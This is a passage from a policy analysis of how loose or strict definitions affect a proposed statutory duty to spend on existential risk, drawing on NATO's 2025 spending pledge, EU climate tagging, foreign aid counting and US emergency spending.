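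The missile line also combines about $8 billion for interceptors, including weapons in space and weapons that would hit a missile soon after launch, with $10.3 billion for satellites that detect and track missiles. The satellite money includes $7.2 billion that was still awaiting approval in the Pentagon's plans.

### The eight totals

Under the loose test, the count starts with CBO's $903 billion for defence, which includes most of the money in the military lines, and adds the civilian lines. For infrastructure failure, it also adds $64 billion that the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 provided for 2026, because better roads, pipes and power lines are less likely to fail. Under the strict test, the count includes only the lines that qualify by purpose. The military lines contain at least $22 billion of reconciliation money, which CBO records in 2025. The strict totals include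 that money wherever those lines qualify, but the loose totals leave it out, so the table slightly understates the difference between the two tests.

| Outcome | Loose effect test | Against the $319 billion duty | Strict purpose test | Against the $319 billion duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | $944 billion | Met, with $625 billion to spare | $1 billion | $318 billion short |
| Unrecoverable loss | $959 billion | Met, with $640 billion to spare | $6 billion | $313 billion short |
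| Global harm | $959 billion | Met, with $640 billion to spare | $113 billion | $206 billion short |
| Infrastructure failure | $1,023 billion | Met, with $704 billion to spare | $141 billion | $178 billion short |

The four loose combinations meet the duty without new spending, while the four strict combinations each fall short by more than half of the duty.

The assumed sums do not affect this pattern. If they were all zero, the loose totals would still be at least $903 billion. Doubling every amount in the widest strict total, including the nuclear and missile lines, would raise it to $282 billion, still less than any of the loose totals.

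The result also holds for countries without very large armed forces. Even Slovenia, which spends 1.61% of GDP on defence, the smallest share among the NATO members that ICDS covers, would meet a 1% duty if its whole defence budget counted.

### Classifications open to dispute

The most consequential choice under the loose test is to count defence spending even when extinction is the only outcome that qualifies. This choice rests on the disputed claims that a nuclear war could kill everyone and that armed forces make such a war less likely. Someone who agrees with Scouras that no credible scenario leads to extinction could exclude the whole defence budget, which would reduce the total from $944 billion to $41 billion and leave a gap of $278 billion. But the loose test sets no minimum effect, so a ministry would need to show only a tiny probability of an effect to count the money again.

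The strict count includes nuclear weapons at global harm because their owners say they exist to prevent nuclear war, which could kill billions through famine. It leaves them out at unrecoverable loss because Ord's estimates imply that humanity would probably recover from most nuclear wars. Both decisions are arguable. Anyone who thinks the arsenal creates the danger would remove it, which would lower the global harm total to $50 billion. Anyone who thinks recovery is unlikely would also count the arsenal at unrecoverable loss, raising that total to $69 billion. Neither change brings the total near $319 billion.

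**Missile defence and warning.** Interceptors protect one country, so the strict test counts them only when the outcome includes damage to national infrastructure. A new generation of warning satellites, with a 2026 budget of $1.4 billion, has a better claim to count under a test of global harm, since reliable warning can prevent a war that starts by mistake. The larger satellite network in low orbit has a weaker claim. Congressional appropriators wrote that it is "not designed to meet the strategic indications and warning requirements", roughly the job of detecting a nuclear attack. The Pentagon has also classified its plans for $7.8 billion of interceptor and hypersonic defence spending, so outsiders cannot check what that money is for.

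Most work against infectious disease prepares for outbreaks that would kill far fewer people than an engineered pathogen might, so it does not pass the strict test under the extinction definition. If a court accepted all $20 billion of this spending because the same laboratories would respond to an engineered virus, the extinction total would be $21 billion and the gap would be $298 billion.

The strict test counts the asteroid and AI lines in full at every level, which is generous. Few asteroids are large enough to threaten the whole species, and much of the search is for objects that could destroy a city or a country. Much government testing of AI systems concerns ordinary security flaws. A stricter official might find less than $1 billion in the federal budget whose main purpose is to prevent human extinction.

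Spending on climate mitigation counts under the global harm definition because unchecked warming would damage economies and food supplies worldwide. But the Act's example covers only sudden and severe changes. Ordinary warming is gradual, so a reader who took those words as a limit could exclude most of the $20 billion.

**Continuity of government.** Plans to keep a government working after a disaster are among the few programmes aimed at recovery, so they count under the unrecoverable-loss definition and the broader ones. They could also preserve a bad government. If the law lists permanent tyranny as an outcome, an official might want to check which powers the plans give leaders in an emergency.

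The strict test excludes the $64 billion from the 2021 infrastructure law because its main purpose is to build and repair ordinary public works. A transport department would probably object, since engineers replace an old bridge partly to keep it from collapsing. Counting the money would raise the widest strict total to $205 billion and cut the gap to $114 billion.

**The armed forces and infrastructure.** A defence ministry could use the same outcome to get far more spending counted. It could argue that the armed forces exist to protect the country from attack, that an attack would destroy power stations and ports, and that preventing this is their main purpose. The argument is hard to refute because the statement of purpose is roughly true. If auditors accepted it, the total would rise to at least $959 billion, and a strict purpose test would have counted all the spending it was meant to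 exclude.

The argument is rejected in this illustration because most defence spending pays for forces that could do many different jobs. The House Appropriations Committee lists $193.3 billion for military personnel's pay and benefits and $294.4 billion for operation and maintenance, which covers fuel, training and repairs. Together they come to $487.7 billion, about one and a half times the duty, and neither is tied to a particular threat. But a statute would have to state this reasoning, because the words "main purpose" do not settle the question.

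### Outcome or connection

In this budget, the choice of connection test changes the total far more than the choice of outcome does. Replacing the loose test with the strict one removes $943 billion if the outcome is extinction and $882 billion if it is infrastructure failure. Changing the outcome from extinction to infrastructure failure adds $79 billion under the loose test and $140 billion under the strict one.

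Under the loose test, widening the outcome adds little to the total, because the total already includes the general military budget and the only programmes left to add are civilian ones, which are much smaller. But for someone who thinks nuclear war could not cause extinction, the total would rise by about $900 billion at the next wider outcome.

Even under a strict connection test, the choice of outcome decides whether the government has $1 billion or $141 billion of qualifying programmes, and therefore whether it must build almost everything from nothing or roughly double what it has. Nuclear weapons account for the largest part of the increase, at $63 billion. A legislature that chose global harm because it wanted more work on pandemics would get a total in which the largest item is missiles, submarines and bombers.

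A test between these two extremes might credit 5% of the defence budget, the share of effort that 80,000 Hours assumed for US officials working on great power war. That would add $45 billion, or about a seventh of the duty. A government would need to credit 35% to meet the duty from defence alone.

Under any of the four outcomes, a law with a loose effect test would count the president's 2027 budget request as a large increase in spending on existential risk, even if its cuts fell on asteroid searches, weapons inspections and disease surveillance. According to CBO, the request would raise annual defence appropriations by $251 billion, to $1,154 billion. It would cut international affairs by $15 billion and science, space and technology by $11 billion, and abolish the Prevention and Public Health Fund, which pays for disease prevention. CBO forecasts that the duty itself would grow by about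 $14 billion, to $333 billion.

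## Spending targets with broad definitions

The count of the American budget was hypothetical, so it can't show whether a finance ministry would choose the widest reading a law allowed, but governments have had real chances to do so. NATO's members, the European Union and the countries that give foreign aid have each promised to spend a fixed share of their income or budget on a defined purpose. The US Congress instead limits spending and exempts emergencies. In each case a definition determines what counts, and outsiders have tried to work out how much of the counted spending fits the purpose.

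### NATO's two definitions

At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO's members agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defence by 2035, replacing the 2% target that Hillebrandt had used as a model. At least 3.5% of GDP is for core defence, and up to 1.5% is for broader spending related to defence and security.

NATO's members have agreed a long definition for the core tier. It covers payments that a national government makes specifically for the needs of its own armed forces, its allies' forces or the alliance as a whole. Police and coastguards count only in proportion to the units that have military training and equipment, can serve under military command and could realistically deploy abroad. Where an activity is partly civilian, such as an airfield or a weather service, a government may count the military part if it can identify or estimate it. The definition excludes civil defence but includes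 soldiers' pensions, so it is precise without being especially narrow.

The leaders gave only a sentence of examples for the broader tier: protecting critical infrastructure, defending networks, preparing civilians, innovating and strengthening the defence industry. Almost any public works programme could arguably fit one of these. The leaders attached no definitions, list of eligible categories, oversight or reporting standards, according to *NATO's spending pledge is no invitation for creative accounting* (2025), an article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. A later Atlantic Council article, *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge*, puts 1.5% of the members' combined GDP at about $825 billion a year, or $390 billion without the United States.

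According to Perot (2025), a Brussels-based analyst, the two tiers differ so much because they were set for different reasons. Military planners had already concluded that most members would need to spend 3–3.5% of GDP to provide the forces NATO's defence plans required. The other 1.5% mainly served to bring the total to 5%, the figure President Trump wanted. Members must submit annual plans for reaching the core target, but apparently not for the broader one.

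Many governments had good reason to look for existing programmes they could relabel as defence, since counting these requires no new taxes, cuts or debt. Britain, France and Italy have all struggled to find the money, according to Reuters' *Analysis-NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026). Before the leaders had signed, *NATO's 1.5%* (Dell'Anna, Tidey and Muñoz Morillo, 2025) quoted a German think tank that feared "creative accounting".

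### The Messina bridge

The best-known example soon came from Italy, where the government plans a €13.5 billion bridge from the mainland to Sicily that should be finished in 2032. In April 2025, a government document described the bridge as strategically important for national and international security because it would help Italian and allied troops to move. Sicily does host important military bases. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister in charge of transport, said in August that the bridge could have a "dual use", civilian and military.

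Landolfi's *Financing the Strait Bridge* describes two attractions for the prime minister's office of counting the bridge towards Italy's NATO spending target. Italy would appear to keep its promises to NATO, and the cost of the bridge might weigh less on the official measures of its public finances. Reaching 5% of GDP would otherwise mean finding more than €70 billion.

In an interview on 2 September 2025, the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, objected that the pledge was not about "bridges that have no strategic military value" or schools that might serve the military in some "imaginary fantasy world", according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Strait Bridge, US*. Salvini's ministry replied that the state had already financed the whole bridge and that using NATO resources was not on the agenda "at the moment". Landolfi writes that the government had abandoned the idea.

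The idea had been losing support before Whitaker spoke, because it had raised doubts in Brussels and among allied governments and might have encouraged similar claims. Political objections ended the attempt, and nobody ruled on whether the bridge met the definition. A ruling would probably have been difficult, since a bridge that carries troops is infrastructure and arguably improves resilience. A less famous project might not have attracted an ambassador's attention.

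The bridge was also a small item. Spread evenly over seven years, its cost would be about €1.9 billion a year, less than 0.1% of Italy's GDP and roughly 6% of what the country needs to fill the broader tier. A much larger change was taking place in the core tier, which was supposed to have strict rules.

### Police, hospitals and roads in the core tier

Italy's core defence spending rose from €33.4 billion in 2024 to €45.3 billion in 2025, according to *Maggiori spese NATO dell'Italia e riclassificazioni* (2026), a note from Osservatorio CPI, an Italian research centre on public finance. This raised spending from 1.5% of GDP to 2%, just enough to meet NATO's old target. But the budget law had not provided for an increase this large. The defence minister, Guido Crosetto, had initially expected the law to bring spending to 1.6%.

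Crosetto later said that Italy had reached 2% by increasing the military focus of areas it had not counted before, including the finance police, the coastguard, space and cyber security, as other countries did. The researchers find this ambiguous, because it could describe a real increase in military work or just a change in accounting. They suspect it was mostly accounting. Italy reported 25,000 more military personnel in a single year, although neither its budget law nor the defence ministry's spending plan had included such an expansion. The government has never explained its criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase was justified. Some of it may have been, because NATO's definition includes police who are trained, equipped and deployable as soldiers.

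Slovenia's prime minister at the time, Robert Golob, openly planned to spend 2% of GDP on the military and weapons and to make up the rest of the 3.5% target with dual-use programmes. The Slovenian government's *It is our responsibility to ensure that Slovenia remains a safe country* (2025) lists hospitals, roads, bridges, tunnels and railways among these programmes, and cites NATO's 2018 methodology in support. According to The Slovenia Times, one candidate was a new national centre for medical emergencies in Ljubljana.

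Slovenia then reported that it had spent 2.01% of GDP on core defence in 2025, meeting the 2% target for the first time. NATO included the figure in its annual report in March 2026. But its experts had visited Slovenia in February, and on 5 May NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, wrote to Golob that Slovenia had reached 2% largely by including projects outside the agreed definition. Without those projects the figure was around 1.6%, a difference of about €300 million, according to CE Report's *Mark Rutte accuses Slovenia of letting down NATO's collective security*. Golob's office answered that there were differing views and that Slovenia favoured a broader understanding of security. The government that replaced Golob's conceded in *Ministers in Brussels Discuss Defense Investments, Capabilities, Ukraine, and Preparations* (2026) that the true figure was 1.57%.

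Czechia had an additional reason to count spending as defence generously, because Czech law lets the government exceed the limit on the state budget by the amount of any defence spending above 2% of GDP. In September 2025 the government proposed a 2026 budget with defence at 2.35% of GDP, which allowed it to go CZK 30.7 billion over the limit. The defence total included CZK 20.1 billion for the transport ministry, up from CZK 136 million in the previous year's budget.

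The Czech Fiscal Council (2025), an independent watchdog, did not find this credible. It pointed out that under NATO's method a construction project counts in full only if its primary purpose is military. If engineers strengthen a civilian bridge so that tanks can cross it, only the extra cost counts. The council wanted the exemption restricted to projects that the government's defence planning committee had discussed and approved.

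That budget lapsed when the country held elections, but the practice continued. Reuters reported that in March 2026 the new government of Andrej Babiš cut the defence ministry's allocation to 1.73% of GDP and still claimed nearly 2.1% for defence as a whole, including road projects that the watchdog doubted. Babiš said that NATO recognises 1.78% for 2026, according to Radio Prague International's *Czechia set to miss NATO's 2% defense spending target*. He also said that the previous government had reported 2.01% for 2025 and that NATO had accepted only 1.85%. Members of that government deny having missed the target.

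NATO officials asked Czechia, Slovenia and Albania to review and resubmit their figures. ICDS reports that all three are below 2% in the revised data for 2025, with Albania lowest at 1.48%. Italy is not one of the three.

### What changed at Ankara

Several people urged NATO to define the broader tier at its next summit, in Ankara in July 2026. The Atlantic Council's 2025 article proposes a shared list of what qualifies, common reporting standards and a ban on relabelling. The cost of reinforcing civilian infrastructure to carry heavy armour would count, but the entire cost of a new high-speed railway would not.

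The Atlantic Council's later article sensibly argues that the goal should be "neither unattainable nor already met", but under its main proposal many countries might have met much of the target from the start. The proposal would count private companies' spending as well as governments', including what firms already spend to comply with existing cyber security rules. It would exclude ordinary capital and operating costs, though someone would have to separate these from the spending that counts.

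*NATO's 1.5 Percent Infrastructure Target* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, recommends that NATO refuse credit for domestic political priorities. It also recommends letting countries that face mass migration count physical barriers on their borders, which a critic of such barriers would see as a domestic political priority. People who ask for a tight definition often expect it to include something they favour.

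The leaders did not take up any of this. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (NATO, 2026) reports that European members and Canada increased core spending by more than $139 billion in 2025, but does not mention the broader tier. NATO had updated its official guidance a week earlier, but the guidance still offers only the sentence of examples. Rutte said that the focus had "shifted decisively from setting targets to delivering results", according to NATO (2026). The official spending figures omit the broader tier, as ICDS notes, so nobody can look up what each country has counted. The next scheduled review is in 2029.

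NATO enforced its existing core definition more firmly that year, including with Slovenia and Czechia, but it did not tighten the loose definition.

### The EU's climate fifth

The European Union set a target of spending at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action. Few EU programmes exist only for the climate, so the European Commission, which manages the budget, gave each type of spending a weight. Spending that contributed significantly to climate goals counted at 100%, spending that contributed moderately at 40%, and everything else at 0%. A €100 million programme with a moderate contribution therefore added €40 million to the total. The Commission adapted the scale from one that donor countries use to label foreign aid.

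The Commission chose the weights and announced whether it had met the target. It reported €216 billion, or 20.1% of the budget. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, concluded that this was at least €72 billion too high and that the real share was around 13%.

Farm subsidies accounted for more than 80% of the excess. The Commission had counted about €103 billion of agricultural spending as climate spending, partly because farmers who receive income support must follow certain environmental rules. The auditors had found in 2021 that this spending had done little to reduce emissions from farming, which had not fallen since 2010. They also thought the Commission had given too much weight to some spending on railways, electricity and biomass.

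Partial weights like these probably kept the overstatement smaller than full credit would have. But because there were only three weights, a farm payment with a slight benefit counted at 40% instead of zero. The Commission also did not subtract programmes that could raise emissions or check afterwards whether the expected benefits had appeared.

The auditors recommended that the Commission justify the weights it gives to farm spending and identify the spending that harms the climate. For 2021–2027 the EU raised its target to 30%. The auditors warned that most of the reporting weaknesses remained.

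### Foreign aid spent at home

In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly called on rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in foreign aid, formally called official development assistance. A committee of donor countries at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, defines the term. To count, aid must come from governments or their agencies, be given as grants or on easy terms, and have the economic development and welfare of developing countries as its main objective. In 2024 only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark reached the target.

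The committee's rules allow a donor to count some of the cost of housing and feeding refugees within its own borders during their first 12 months. The argument for this is decent, since the refugees have usually fled poor countries and need food and shelter wherever they are. But the money stays in the donor's economy and does nothing to develop the country they left. The government would also have to look after them even without an aid target.

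Germany first met the target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid in 2016, soon after about a million asylum seekers had arrived. About a quarter of the aid it reported that year was spent on refugees at home, which the rules allowed it to count. Without that spending, the figure would have been a little over 0.5%. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, such costs rose to about 14% of all the aid reported by members of the OECD's Development Assistance Committee. Australia and Luxembourg choose not to count them.

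Britain's aid target is the closest of the four cases to a spending duty for existential risk because it is set in law. A 2015 Act requires the government to spend 0.7% of national income on aid. If the government misses the target, a minister must explain why to Parliament, and the Act prevents the courts from intervening. The government cut aid to about 0.5% in 2021 without repealing the Act.

After this reduction, the government treated 0.5% more as a ceiling than as a minimum, and the broad definition of aid began to do harm. In 2022 Britain spent about £3.7 billion of its aid budget, nearly 29% of the total, on refugees in the United Kingdom. The Treasury provided some extra money, but much of this spending displaced programmes abroad. An over-inclusive definition usually lets a government avoid doing more, but under a fixed budget it can also leave less money for the work the target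 was meant to promote. A law on existential risk could have the same result if, for example, a treasury set aside exactly 1% of GDP and paid for flood repairs out of it first.

Britain's official aid watchdog suggested in 2023 that the government either cap the share of aid spent on refugees at home, as Sweden had planned to do, or guarantee a minimum for the foreign ministry's own programmes. The committee had clarified the counting rules in 2017 but kept the 12-month allowance.

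### American emergencies

US budget rules give officials the opposite incentive. Congress sometimes sets legal caps on the spending it approves each year, and money it labels as emergency spending does not count towards the caps. A broad definition of an emergency therefore lets legislators spend more.

In practice, an emergency is whatever Congress labels as one, because no one has the job of checking whether an item meets the legal criteria. *The $15 Trillion Emergency Spending Loophole* (Lett, 2025), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, traces these criteria to 1991, when the White House budget office decided that emergency spending should be necessary, sudden, urgent, unforeseen and not permanent. Congress wrote them into law in 2011.

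In the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, Congress agreed to spending caps that were expected to help save $182 billion by 2025. Over the same period, it passed two emergency bills totaling $206 billion, for disaster relief and for aid to Ukraine, Israel and the Indo-Pacific. It also added more than $138 billion of emergency money to ordinary annual spending bills, mostly for routine government operations. This emergency spending, which was exempt from the caps, came to $344 billion, nearly twice the expected saving.

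Lett estimates that Congress has labelled $12.5 trillion, in 2025 dollars, as emergency spending since 1991, and that the borrowing has cost another $2.5 trillion in interest. The $15 trillion total covers everything that escaped the normal limits, which is far more than the amount Congress mislabelled. Five laws passed in response to the Great Recession and Covid-19 account for about $5.2 trillion of the $12.5 trillion, and annual spending in the years around those two crises accounts for another $2.4 trillion. Together that is about 60%, and most of it went to events that were sudden and urgent on any fair reading. The total also includes special categories for wars and disasters that Congress exempted separately. The interest figure assumes that the government borrowed all the money except in years when it ran a surplus.

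War spending is better evidence of abuse. Congress put about $2 trillion through special accounts for the wars that followed the September 2001 attacks, although a war in its fifteenth year is not unforeseen. Money outside the Pentagon's regular budget averaged 18% of its funding between 2001 and 2023. The Biden administration stopped using the main account in 2021. Disaster relief has a similar problem. About 70% of the money for FEMA's main relief fund between 1964 and 2020 came from additional bills, even though some hurricanes and floods happen every year.

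These criteria also make it easier for legislators who follow them faithfully to fund the response to a catastrophe than its prevention. The need to stockpile vaccines against a pandemic that scientists expect is neither sudden nor unforeseen, so the cost should fit under the cap alongside other spending, but the cost of treating victims after an outbreak is exempt.

Lett proposes that Congress enforce the criteria, require more votes to use the emergency label, publish better records, and offset emergency spending with equal cuts over the next five years. The offset is the cleverest of these because it doesn't depend on a better definition. Legislators would gain much less from stretching the label if they had to make up the money later. But the offset would also force cuts after a real disaster, possibly during a recession.

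### Comparing the cases

| Case | Target or limit | Reported | Stricter count | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia's core defence, 2025 | 2% of GDP | 2.01% | 1.57% | NATO rejected the claim and a new government conceded |
| Czechia's core defence, 2025 | 2% of GDP | 2.01% | 1.86% | NATO revised the figure; former ministers dispute it |
| Italy's core defence, 2025 | 2% of GDP | 2.0% | Unknown, perhaps 1.6% | No correction |
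| EU climate spending, 2014–2020 | 20% of the budget | 20.1% | About 13% | Auditors objected after the period had ended |
| Germany's foreign aid, 2016 | 0.7% of national income | 0.7% | A little over 0.5% | None needed, since the rules allowed it |
| US spending caps, 2023–2025 | $182 billion of expected savings | Caps kept on paper | $344 billion spent outside them | No correction |

Four of the five reported shares were within a tenth of a percentage point of the target, and Germany's matched it. A country that was really building up an army or an aid programme would usually overshoot or fall short by more. It looks as though officials started from the target and added items until they reached it. This is only a suspicion, because a government that takes a target seriously may also plan its spending to meet it exactly.

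The outcome depended on who checked the claims as well as on the written definition. America's five criteria for an emergency are about as demanding as NATO's rules for core defence, but only NATO has staff who check claims against the text and have no budget of their own to protect. NATO also checks quickly. It corrected Slovenia's 2025 figure by mid-2026, whereas the EU's auditors published their findings on climate spending more than a year after the seven-year budget ended. For aid, the donors that want to meet the target also sit on the committee that defines it.

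The Czech government had both kinds of incentive to label roads as defence spending, since the label helped it to meet a NATO target and to exceed a national spending limit. A law on existential risk could create the same combination by accident. If legislators exempted qualifying spending from their fiscal rules to protect it from cuts, every ministry would want its programmes to qualify, even ministries that did not care about the target.

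### One pledge, a tight tier and a loose one

NATO's two spending tiers offer an unusually good comparison because the same governments accepted both on the same day. In July 2026, one year into a ten-year effort, Rutte said that European members and Canada were already investing around 4% of GDP in defence and security (NATO, 2026). Core spending by the same countries was 2.3% of GDP in 2025, and ICDS reports an estimate of 2.53% for 2026. The difference is roughly 1.5% of GDP, which equals the entire target for the broader tier. *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026), a Dublin City University commentary, gives figures of 2.31% for core spending and 3.76% for the total, which would put spending in the broader tier at about 97% of its target.

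After a year, the loosely defined target was almost met, while the tightly defined one was still about a percentage point short. Most of the spending counted toward the loose target must already have existed. For these countries, 1.5% of GDP is about $390 billion a year. Their core spending rose by $139 billion in 2025, and Rutte said that the extra money of 2025 and 2026 had already reached the limit of what armies and factories could absorb. Nobody has reported a simultaneous rise in civilian resilience spending almost three times as large as the 2025 increase in core spending.

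Some countries may have filled the tier for related spending with projects that do serve defence. Estonia's prime minister says the country spends 5.4% of GDP on core defence and 1.5% on related projects, and a country on Russia's border has good reason to protect its power lines. Italy plans to present a combined 2.8% for 2026, but Reuters reports that most of the increase comes from domestic security, such as police duties.

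The comparison has a weakness, because the tight tier differs from the loose one in its annual plans, published figures and inspectors as well as its wording. A tight definition also does not produce spending on its own. Poland, Lithuania and Estonia, where fear of Russia is strongest, are among the countries that spend the largest shares of GDP on core defence, and they would probably have spent the money under any definition. The wording mattered most for governments that were reluctant to spend.

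The loose tier also contains the work that someone worried about existential risk would most like NATO to promote. Since 2016 the alliance has had seven basic requirements for resilience, which include continuity of government, secure food and water, and the ability to cope with mass casualties. These fall largely in the loose tier, partly because the core definition excludes civil defence. If a government already meets its target for that tier, the pledge gives it no reason to build another shelter or grain store. NATO members are therefore under strong pressure to buy weapons and very little pressure to help people survive a catastrophe, which none of the leaders seems to have intended.

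### The defence of flexible definitions

Countries sometimes have to accept vague wording to reach an agreement. Golob told Slovenians in June 2025 that their country had not opposed the pledge because the text contained enough safeguards. The Slovenian government's *The declaration is beneficial to Slovenia* (2025) describes flexibility about what counts as broader defence spending as one of these safeguards. The Atlantic Council's 2025 article criticises the loose tier but accepts that the compromise gave NATO time and consensus.

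The drafters used ambiguity elsewhere in the declaration too. Spain's prime minister insisted that his country was exempt from the new targets, while Rutte insisted that there were no exemptions. Perot shows that the text can support both claims. The English version commits "Allies" to the target, which might mean only some of them, while the equally valid French version says "les Alliés", which means all of them. NATO's members might not have agreed unanimously to a clearer sentence.

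Flexible definitions also have a practical advantage, because drafters cannot foresee every need. The war in Ukraine has shown how much an army depends on civilian power grids, bridges and communications, which an old-fashioned definition of defence would leave out. When Covid-19 arrived, Congress needed to spend enormous sums within weeks, and a narrow list of permitted emergencies might have delayed it. The argument is stronger for a law on existential risk, because the next serious danger may be one that no drafter has thought of.

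The need to win agreement is a weaker reason for flexible wording than it appears. Slovenia accepted the pledge, tried to meet the core target with hospitals and roads, and still fell short, so its consent added little to NATO's defences. Flexible wording may have helped win acceptance of the 3.5% tier, which did bring new money, but Perot's account suggests that NATO would have asked for most of that money under a different American president, without the extra 1.5%. Vague wording is also a poor way to prepare for surprises. NATO adapts to changing military needs by revising its list of required capabilities every four years, without letting each country decide for itself what belongs on the list.

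Agreeing on a loose duty to spend on existential risk has value when the alternative is no law, because a parliament might find it easier to tighten the definition later than to start again. The four cases give little reason to expect this. The EU raised its climate target while keeping most of the weaknesses in its reporting, the aid committee kept its refugee allowance, and NATO had the chance to define its broader tier but left it alone. Once governments rely on a generous count, adopting a stricter one makes them look as if they are breaking a promise.

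### How far the analogy goes

Existential risk would probably be harder to define and police than any of these subjects. Officials can count tanks and soldiers, measure emissions and trace a grant to the country that received it, but they cannot observe a fall in the chance of human extinction. NATO also had decades of shared practice to build on, because it had published spending figures on a common definition since 1963. Nearly every member has a defence ministry, whose budget usually makes up most of the country's total. No government has a ministry of existential risk, so nearly all the spending would have to come from programmes with other main purposes. The EU's climate target is the closer comparison in that respect, and it had the worst overstatement of the targets that an outside body checked.

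NATO also had a powerful member that wanted the rules enforced. The United States had soldiers and money at stake, and its ambassador was willing to embarrass an ally over a bridge. The main beneficiaries of a law on existential risk would be people in other countries and future generations, who have no similar representative to push for enforcement.

Other differences make the analogy too pessimistic. None of the four arrangements lets a court decide what counts. NATO's pledge and the EU's target are political commitments, Congress decides for itself what counts as an emergency, and Britain's Act keeps the question out of court. A duty that courts could enforce might work differently, because the Supreme Court held the whistleblower Somers firmly to a statutory definition. The sums could also be smaller, and a duty to spend 0.1% of GDP might be easy to meet with real work on existential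 risk.

The cases are also not a fair sample of spending targets, because auditors, journalists and think tanks tend to write about targets that go wrong, not definitions that work without dispute. The cases are good evidence that governments will use a loose definition when they are short of a target, but they don't reliably show how often this happens.

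## What a narrow definition leaves unfunded

A very tight definition, which a legislature might prefer after seeing what governments did with loose ones, causes mistakes that are harder to notice. When a government counts a bridge as defence, auditors can find the bridge in the accounts, but a programme that never got funding won't be there.

A narrow definition can miss a danger its drafters had in mind because the outcome falls short of extinction, a closed list of hazards omits it, the harm comes through a chain of lesser crises, or a cut-off on likelihood or time excludes rare events.

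### Disasters that leave survivors

Shulman and Thornley cite a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause human extinction. On those guesses, about four in five pandemics that killed at least a billion people would leave survivors, and a law limited to extinction would not cover them.

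A narrow definition leaves the most unfunded when the law also has a strict connection test. In the count of the American budget, this combination excluded all the assumed pandemic spending. Mask factories and hospital beds would not qualify, although they could stop a lesser pandemic from killing a billion people.

### Hazards missing from the list

RAND assessed only six hazards, although the American law it worked under left its list open to others. Officials in the United Kingdom have relied on a list for years. The classified National Security Risk Assessment ranks dangers, and the government publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. Both influence what departments prepare for, though neither sets a spending quota.

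*Written evidence (RSK0092)*, which Hilton submitted to a House of Lords committee, describes several risks that were added late to the government's risk register. Hilton is an affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and drew on interviews with a dozen current and former civil servants. Officials added volcanic ash only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, even though records from the 1700s suggested that such an event was highly probable. They added disinformation in 2020, after it had led to attacks on 5G equipment.

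The most expensive gap was in planning for pandemics other than influenza. Before Covid-19, the register gave pandemic influenza a high priority but estimated that "emerging infectious diseases" might cause up to 100 deaths. Academic papers available in 2017 warned that pandemics other than influenza could kill millions. The health department planned for the influenza scenario, and its strategy did not discuss lockdowns. Hilton reports that the focus on influenza also affected stockpiles and vaccine development.

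The civil servants in these interviews thought the 2017 estimates had been reasonable on the evidence at the time. Competent people drafting a closed list could likewise omit the next disaster in good faith. Officials can revise a register themselves, but a list in a statute stays the same until legislators find time to amend it.

### Chains of lesser crises

In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, a 2021 CSER submission to the British government, Maas, Cooke and colleagues point out that hazards such as food insecurity, international conflict and future attempts to engineer the climate can combine into a catastrophe even if each would fall short of one alone. For example, a drought could ruin harvests in several exporting countries, their governments could ban food exports, and the resulting hunger could push two nuclear-armed neighbours into war. A law that covered only events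 that could each kill a tenth of humanity would count work on the war but probably not work on the harvests or the export bans.

Hilton found a similar gap in the British documents. The classified assessment described food shortages as a common consequence of several risks, but the public register left them out because it listed risks rather than their consequences.

Maas and colleagues would classify global catastrophic risks by the original hazard and also by the critical systems that fail, how the harm spreads, and how prevention fails. This seems a better way to study such disasters, but it would be difficult to use in a spending law. Almost any road, port or power line belongs to some critical system, so the method could count as much ordinary spending as the infrastructure clause in the American Act does. Drafters who want to cover chains of crises will have to rely on the connection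 test to limit the total.

### Cut-offs on likelihood and time

Requiring a minimum likelihood keeps officials from spending money on extremely remote dangers. Problems arise from where governments set that minimum and how they estimate likelihood.

According to StreetGuide's *Emergencies* (2019), the British government said in 2019 that it judged how likely each risk was to occur within two years. A risk had to meet the legal definition of a "civil emergency" and exceed a likelihood threshold, which Hilton gives as one in 100,000 years. Hilton also reports that officials shortened the assessment period from five years to two in 2019.

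A threshold like this ignores how many people an event would kill. An event that kills 20 million people once every 200,000 years kills an average of 100 people a year, the same as a disaster that kills 1,000 people every decade. The British rule would exclude the first and include the second. It would also exclude a large asteroid strike. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate of one in a million for such a strike over the next century, about a thousandth of the British threshold, yet the American and European space agencies both run planetary defence programmes.

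The length of the period matters most for dangers that build up over time. Maas and colleagues cite models in which the chance of nuclear war may be as high as 1.17% a year. At that rate, the chance is about 2.3% over two years, but nearly 60% over the lifetime of a child born today. The annual figure is at the high end, but lower risks accumulate in the same way. New technologies are a harder case, because their risk over the next two years may be small and a poor guide to the risk in ten.

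Hilton's strongest objection is that a likelihood threshold assumes officials can estimate likelihood reasonably well. They cannot do so for unprecedented dangers, so whether the government plans for these dangers at all depends on a very speculative number. The government had argued in its consultation that planning for "statistically unlikely" existential risks might not be practicable. Maas and colleagues accept this for supernovae but not for most of the other risks.

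The British rules have changed since then. In January 2023, a member of the Lords committee complained that the system rarely looked beyond two years and was biased against unlikely but severe risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). The minister replied that a new classified assessment had faced extensive outside challenge, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). For the register published later that year, officials assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years and deliberate attacks over two. They now review the assessment on a rolling basis, but they have removed slow-building "chronic" risks from the register. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the government to assess chronic risks over 15 to 25 years. Because the full assessment is secret,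 outsiders cannot easily check whether the old likelihood threshold survives. A new Lords committee on national resilience had until 30 November 2026 to report, according to Hazards Forum (2026).

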